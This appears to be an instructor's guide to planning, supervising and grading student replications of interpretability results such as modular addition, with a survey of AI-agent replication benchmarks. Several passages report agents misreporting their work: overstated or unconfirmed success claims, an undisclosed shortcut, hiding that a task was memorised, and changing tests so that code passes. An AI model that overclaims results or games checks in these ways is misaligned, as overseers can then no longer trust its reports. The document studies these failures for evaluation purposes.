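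| Main risk | The data are easier than language | Hand-picked latents | Time lost on tuning |

A strict replication is possible only on the artificial data, because the student can count the recovered features. On language models, matching even a clear published number can take a lot of compute. Training the two autoencoders needed to repeat the 42% overlap in Pythia 160M would take about 33 hours on an A100. Training on less data isn't a fair substitute, because Paulo and Belrose found that overlap grows with training time.

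The direction of an effect is a better target for replication. A team could train L1 and TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 small, with two seeds each and about the same L0, and predict that the L1 pair will share more latents than the TopK pair. This repeats a published comparison and takes a few GPU hours. The team could then use blind labelling to test whether people understand the shared latents better than the unshared ones, and whether they understand either group better than latents from a shuffled model. These questions are more open, and either result would be informative, provided the team fixed its sampling and scoring rules before anyone looked at a latent.

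## Scheduling, supervising and grading the replication

Modular addition is the easiest of the five results to schedule, because a training run takes less than two hours on a laptop and Nanda and colleagues published measurements for five networks. In the twelve-week plan below, a team of three reimplements their experiment and then tests whether each frequency in its network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. Each student works 5 hours a week, which gives the team the same 180 hours as the earlier budget.

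| Week | Work | Due at the end of the week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Practise caching and ablation on GPT-2 small | A logit difference that equals the sum of its contributions |
| 2 | Work through addition modulo 7 by hand and write the frequency analysis | Code that recovers frequencies from an artificial neuron-logit map |
| 3 | Write a prediction for every figure | Dated predictions, tolerances and controls |
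| 4 | Train five networks and open one | First figure: training and test loss |
| 5 | Find the key frequencies | Second figure: the spectrum of the neuron-logit map |
| 6 | Remove the key frequencies, then keep only those | Causal test and a decision on scope |
| 7 | Run the unchanged code on a second network | The same figures for a second seed |
| 8 | Analyse the other three networks | One table for all five seeds |
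| 9–10 | Run the clock and pizza tests on each frequency | One figure for the extension |
| 11 | Draft the report while another team reruns the code | Draft and a list of what broke |
| 12 | Revise | Final report and oral defence |

The team opens only one network in week 4 because people tend to adjust their analysis to the network they are studying. The other four then show whether the code works on networks it wasn't written for. Saving the weights every 100 epochs takes about 360 MB per network.

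Two weeks is a short time for writing. Northeastern University's interpretability course spends its last four weeks on drafts, peer review, talks and editing. The team can save some time by reusing the predictions from week 3 in its methods section.

### Narrowing the project in week 6

By the end of week 6, the team should have a network that generalised late and a causal test that it can interpret. If it lacks either, it should narrow the project then, while half the term remains.

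If no network has generalised, the team should take a trained one from the instructor, who needs to keep one ready. The team can then no longer test the claim about how grokking unfolds, but it can still test whether a trained network adds using a few frequencies. If the network generalises but the causal test gives the wrong result, the team should keep its own network, drop the extension and spend weeks 9 and 10 looking for the cause. A team that is only behind schedule can analyse two networks instead of five.

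The team shouldn't widen its tolerances or report only the seed that worked, because either would make the result look better without making the project smaller.

### What counts as a successful replication

Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can reproduce machine learning papers, fix a "match target" for each paper before any attempt. It records the experiment's configuration, the metric, the published value, what the value covers and how close an attempt must come. Students can use the same form:

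| Measurement | Published value | Counts as a match |
|---|---|---|
| Delay between fitting the training and test pairs | Thousands of epochs | At least 2,000 epochs |
| Number of key frequencies | 3 to 5 | 3 to 6 |
| Variance of each projection explained by one wave | 93–99% | At least 90% |
| Fall in loss with only the key frequencies | 70–74% | 60–80% |
| Loss without the key frequencies | 5.27 to 11 | Above 4.73, the loss of uniform guessing |
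| Loss without the same number of other frequencies, chosen at random | – | Below 10⁻⁶ |

The last row is a control. If removing random frequencies did as much damage as removing the key ones, the network would depend on its whole spectrum, and the team couldn't claim that the key frequencies were special. The team should repeat the control with about 20 random sets of frequencies.

A single tolerance for every measurement would work badly. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) allows a 5% deviation when checking whether interpretability results replicate. That would be too strict here, because the final test losses of the five published addition networks already differ by up to 14%.

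The team also has to decide how many seeds must match. If a correct network falls within the tolerance 90% of the time, all five seeds will match only 59% of the time, but at least four will match 92% of the time, so "four out of five" is a fairer rule than "all five". A fixed seed, which the *Group Research Project* at Adam Mickiewicz University requires, lets someone else repeat a run exactly, but it can't show how much the result varies between seeds.

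Finally, the team lists every departure from the paper, with its reason and likely effect. For modular addition, the list should include the threshold for key frequencies, which the paper doesn't give, and the chosen reading of restricted loss. Even a small unreported choice can make a second run give a different result. Bai and colleagues describe an AI agent that reported a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit that predicts acronyms. A second run gave 0.72, because the agent had used only the first 20 examples and hadn't said so.

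### A failed claim or a bug

When a result doesn't match, the team should first rerun its week 2 test on the artificial map. If the code still recovers the planted frequencies, two teams can exchange their networks and analysis code:

| Result of the exchange | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The team's code also fails on the other network | A bug in the analysis |
| The other team's code also fails on this network | The training, or the claim itself |
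| Both combinations work | A setting that suits only some networks, such as the frequency threshold |

If the team suspects a problem with the training, it should first print the weight decay and the training set size, which are the usual causes of failure.

One network that misses the target is weak evidence against the paper. If each correct network has a 90% chance of matching, the chance that at least one of five misses is 41%, but the chance that three or more miss is less than 1%. A team that has passed the other checks and sees three misses can report that the claim failed under its settings. It shouldn't conclude that the original experiment was wrong, because both teams may have misread the paper in the same way.

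This kind of diagnosis is often impossible with larger experiments. In 76 of the 400 attempts that Salunkhe and colleagues studied, the agent ran the right experiment but didn't match the target result. They couldn't tell whether the agent had made a mistake or the seed and hardware had caused the difference, because nobody had reproduced those papers on the same computers.

Instructors disagree about how to value incomplete work. UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026) values partial success on a hard problem above a complete answer to a trivial one, and requires students to define success in their proposal. The *Building LLM Reasoners Final Project* instructions warn that "a half-implemented system does not make a good project outcome". Both positions are reasonable if the instructor separates a negative result from unfinished work. A team has finished an experiment if it ran its causal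 test on five networks, got the wrong answer and ruled out four causes, but not if its training code never ran, however honest its report is.

### What AI agents can already do

Students can copy a public solution or have a coding agent run the basic modular addition experiment for them, though agents have had mixed results with less familiar papers.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could rebuild 20 papers from the 2024 ICML conference without the authors' code. The best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% on rubrics developed with the papers' authors. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by people with machine learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. Both models are now several generations old.

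Salunkhe and colleagues tested whether AI agents could reproduce results from 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The best agent reproduced 41% of results when the code, data and weights had been released, and 27% when it had to train the model. When the agent also had to write the code, the best success rate was 15%. Failed attempts used on average 29% of their allowed computing time, so lack of time wasn't the main problem. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent rebuilt the method but never checked any of it against the paper's numbers. Agents claimed 128 successes, but the automated auditor confirmed only 73 across all runs.

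These figures probably understate what students can get from an assistant. The researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, and a term project is much smaller than most conference papers. Salunkhe and colleagues also report that recent models score close to the maximum on CORE-Bench, an older benchmark in which agents rerun released code. An instructor should therefore give little credit for a rerun.

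The tests on interpretability are closer to a student's task. Bai and colleagues had an agent replicate ten known results, including modular addition, induction heads and indirect object identification. All ten replications failed the check for error bars or other measures of uncertainty. In the replication of indirect object identification, the agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference, which means the circuit on its own gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the right one.

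Agents may also have memorised the answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the indirect object identification circuit. It correctly listed the name movers, the S-inhibition heads and most of the rest without running any experiments. When it analysed the heads as an agent, it didn't mention that it recognised the task. To test whether it used the experimental results, the researchers mixed them with randomly shuffled ones. Its accuracy fell substantially once the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory alone can't explain its performance.

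Memorised answers are less useful in modular addition, because the frequencies a model learns depend on the random seed. In indirect object identification, a student could get a correct list of attention heads from an experiment, a public notebook or an AI assistant's memory.

Open-ended research is still much harder for agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 in API credits and additional GPU time. It did nearly all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, but the original authors rejected both of its papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

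The agent dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests. For one paper, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. When reviews by other AI systems pointed out serious problems, it mostly added caveats instead of changing the experiment. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had similar problems. This evidence comes from only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Both questions were much harder than a student's extension, so an assistant may well complete the clock and pizza tests.

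### What students should write themselves

ARENA used to advise learners to do its exercises without GitHub Copilot, because working out details such as the matrix multiplications in attention helps them understand the model. Callum McDougall, who wrote much of its new material, has partly changed his mind. In *New ARENA material* (2026), he leans towards recommending that more people use language models to get through the material faster and do only the exercises that seem worthwhile.

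McDougall gives four reasons to use guided exercises instead of just a paper and Claude Code. First, ARENA has tested the notebooks, so learners don't lose time to broken imports or old library versions. Second, the explanations and tests introduce ideas in a useful order. Third, the exercises connect each method to the rest of the field. Fourth, they encourage scepticism. In one exercise, learners get a failed attempt to steer a model and have to explain what went wrong. He warns that agents write good first drafts but may later change a test so that their code passes.

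If students choose a replication, Calvin University asks them to match one published number, write part of the code themselves and then extend the result. In its 2026 project advice, the university also recommends that they close the source, try to reimplement it from their notes, reopen it when they fail, and repeat. This is slow, but it shows students which steps they only thought they understood.

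McDougall is advising people who want to learn a lot quickly, whereas an instructor also has to certify what each student can do. A sensible compromise for a term project is to have students write the operations that the claim depends on. In modular addition, these are the attention layer, the function that finds the key frequencies and the function that removes them, perhaps 50 lines in all. An assistant can write the plotting code, save the checkpoints and explain error messages.

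Students should also disclose how they used AI assistants. The University of Toronto's *Project Report* (2025) instructions require teams to submit all chat transcripts directly related to preparing the report. A mentor can use transcripts to see where a team got stuck, but they can't prove that a student wrote something unaided. The benchmarks above measure what agents produce, not what students learn from using them, so the instructor has to test students' learning directly.

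### Testing what students understand

A 30-minute oral defence per team is long enough for all four of the tests below. Each student should answer questions about a part of the project that someone else led. A good opening question is why the loss rises above 4.73, the loss from uniform guessing, when the team removes the key frequencies. It does so because the remaining logits favour wrong answers.

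**Predicting an unseen ablation.** The instructor picks one frequency from the student's own network, which public solutions don't cover, and asks which wrong answers will score almost as high as the right one if only that frequency remains. The student writes down a prediction, runs the ablation and explains any difference. For frequency 31, answers that are off by 51 score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, because 31 × 51 = 1,581, which is one less than 14 × 113.

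**Finding a planted error.** The program should still run and produce a plausible plot with the error in it. In the `split_logits` function from the grokking section, the instructor can replace `mask[k, k] = mask[-k, -k] = 1` with `mask[k, k] = 1`. The function then keeps only half of each wave and leaves the other half in the remaining logits. Accuracy with only the key frequencies stays high, but the loss is typically thousands of times larger than it should be, and removing the key frequencies seems to do little harm. Students get 10 minutes and no assistant. Even if they don't find the line, they should be able to explain how accuracy can be high when the loss is so large.

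To test whether the team's code depends on the original experiment, the instructor trains a network beforehand with modulus 109 instead of 113, and the team analyses it during the defence. Code with 113 hard-coded will fail or find the wrong frequencies. For indirect object identification, the equivalent test is a new sentence template. An assistant could adapt the code in advance, so students should also predict what will change and what won't.

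### A rubric and two imagined submissions

PaperBench has a useful grading structure, with rubrics that divide each replication into small pass-or-fail requirements weighted by importance. Some requirements concern the code, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper's. The graders run each submission on a fresh machine, so they don't have to trust results saved by the AI agent.

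A teacher should also run the code. In PaperBench, o1's scores for code alone had a correlation of only 0.48 with its scores on the full test. Bai and colleagues built an automated evaluator that agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time when it could run the code, but only about 45% of the time when it couldn't. Their human experts took an average of one hour to check each agent replication. At that rate, checking ten teams' work and holding a half-hour defence with each team would take about 15 hours.

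The following rubric gives no points just for matching the published numbers. Suppose that two teams submit their work:

- Team A matches every published number on five networks, and its code runs first time. But it uploaded its predictions together with its results, and it lists no departures, although it chose its own frequency threshold. It has no random-frequency control. In the extension, it calls every frequency a pizza on the basis of one measurement. At the defence, nobody can predict the ablation or explain the planted error.
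- Team B has five networks that generalise, but in four of them, keeping only the key frequencies raises the loss. Its code passes the artificial test, and another team's code gives the same result. Team B drops the extension and rules out weight decay, the size of the training set and numerical precision, but doesn't find the cause. Its members answer most questions well.

| Criterion | Points | Team A | Team B |
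|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions and tolerances dated before the runs | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Code that runs on a fresh machine, with correct core operations | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| Evidence from several seeds, a causal test and a control | 20 | 15 | 13 |
| Account of departures and mismatches | 15 | 4 | 14 |
| Extension, or the search for a cause if the team dropped it | 15 | 9 | 11 |
| Individual understanding at the defence | 25 | 7 | 21 |
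| **Total** | **100** | **52** | **80** |

Team B loses points for code because its training may contain a bug that the team never found. It still gets the better grade because it tested its own result and can explain what it did. This ranking depends on the rubric's weights. If matching the published numbers earned 40 points and the rest of the rubric shrank to 60, Team A would get 71 points, and Team B would get 68 if half its numbers matched.

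The last criterion applies to each student separately, so teammates can get different grades. If one member of Team A correctly answered every question at the defence, that student would get 70 instead of 52.
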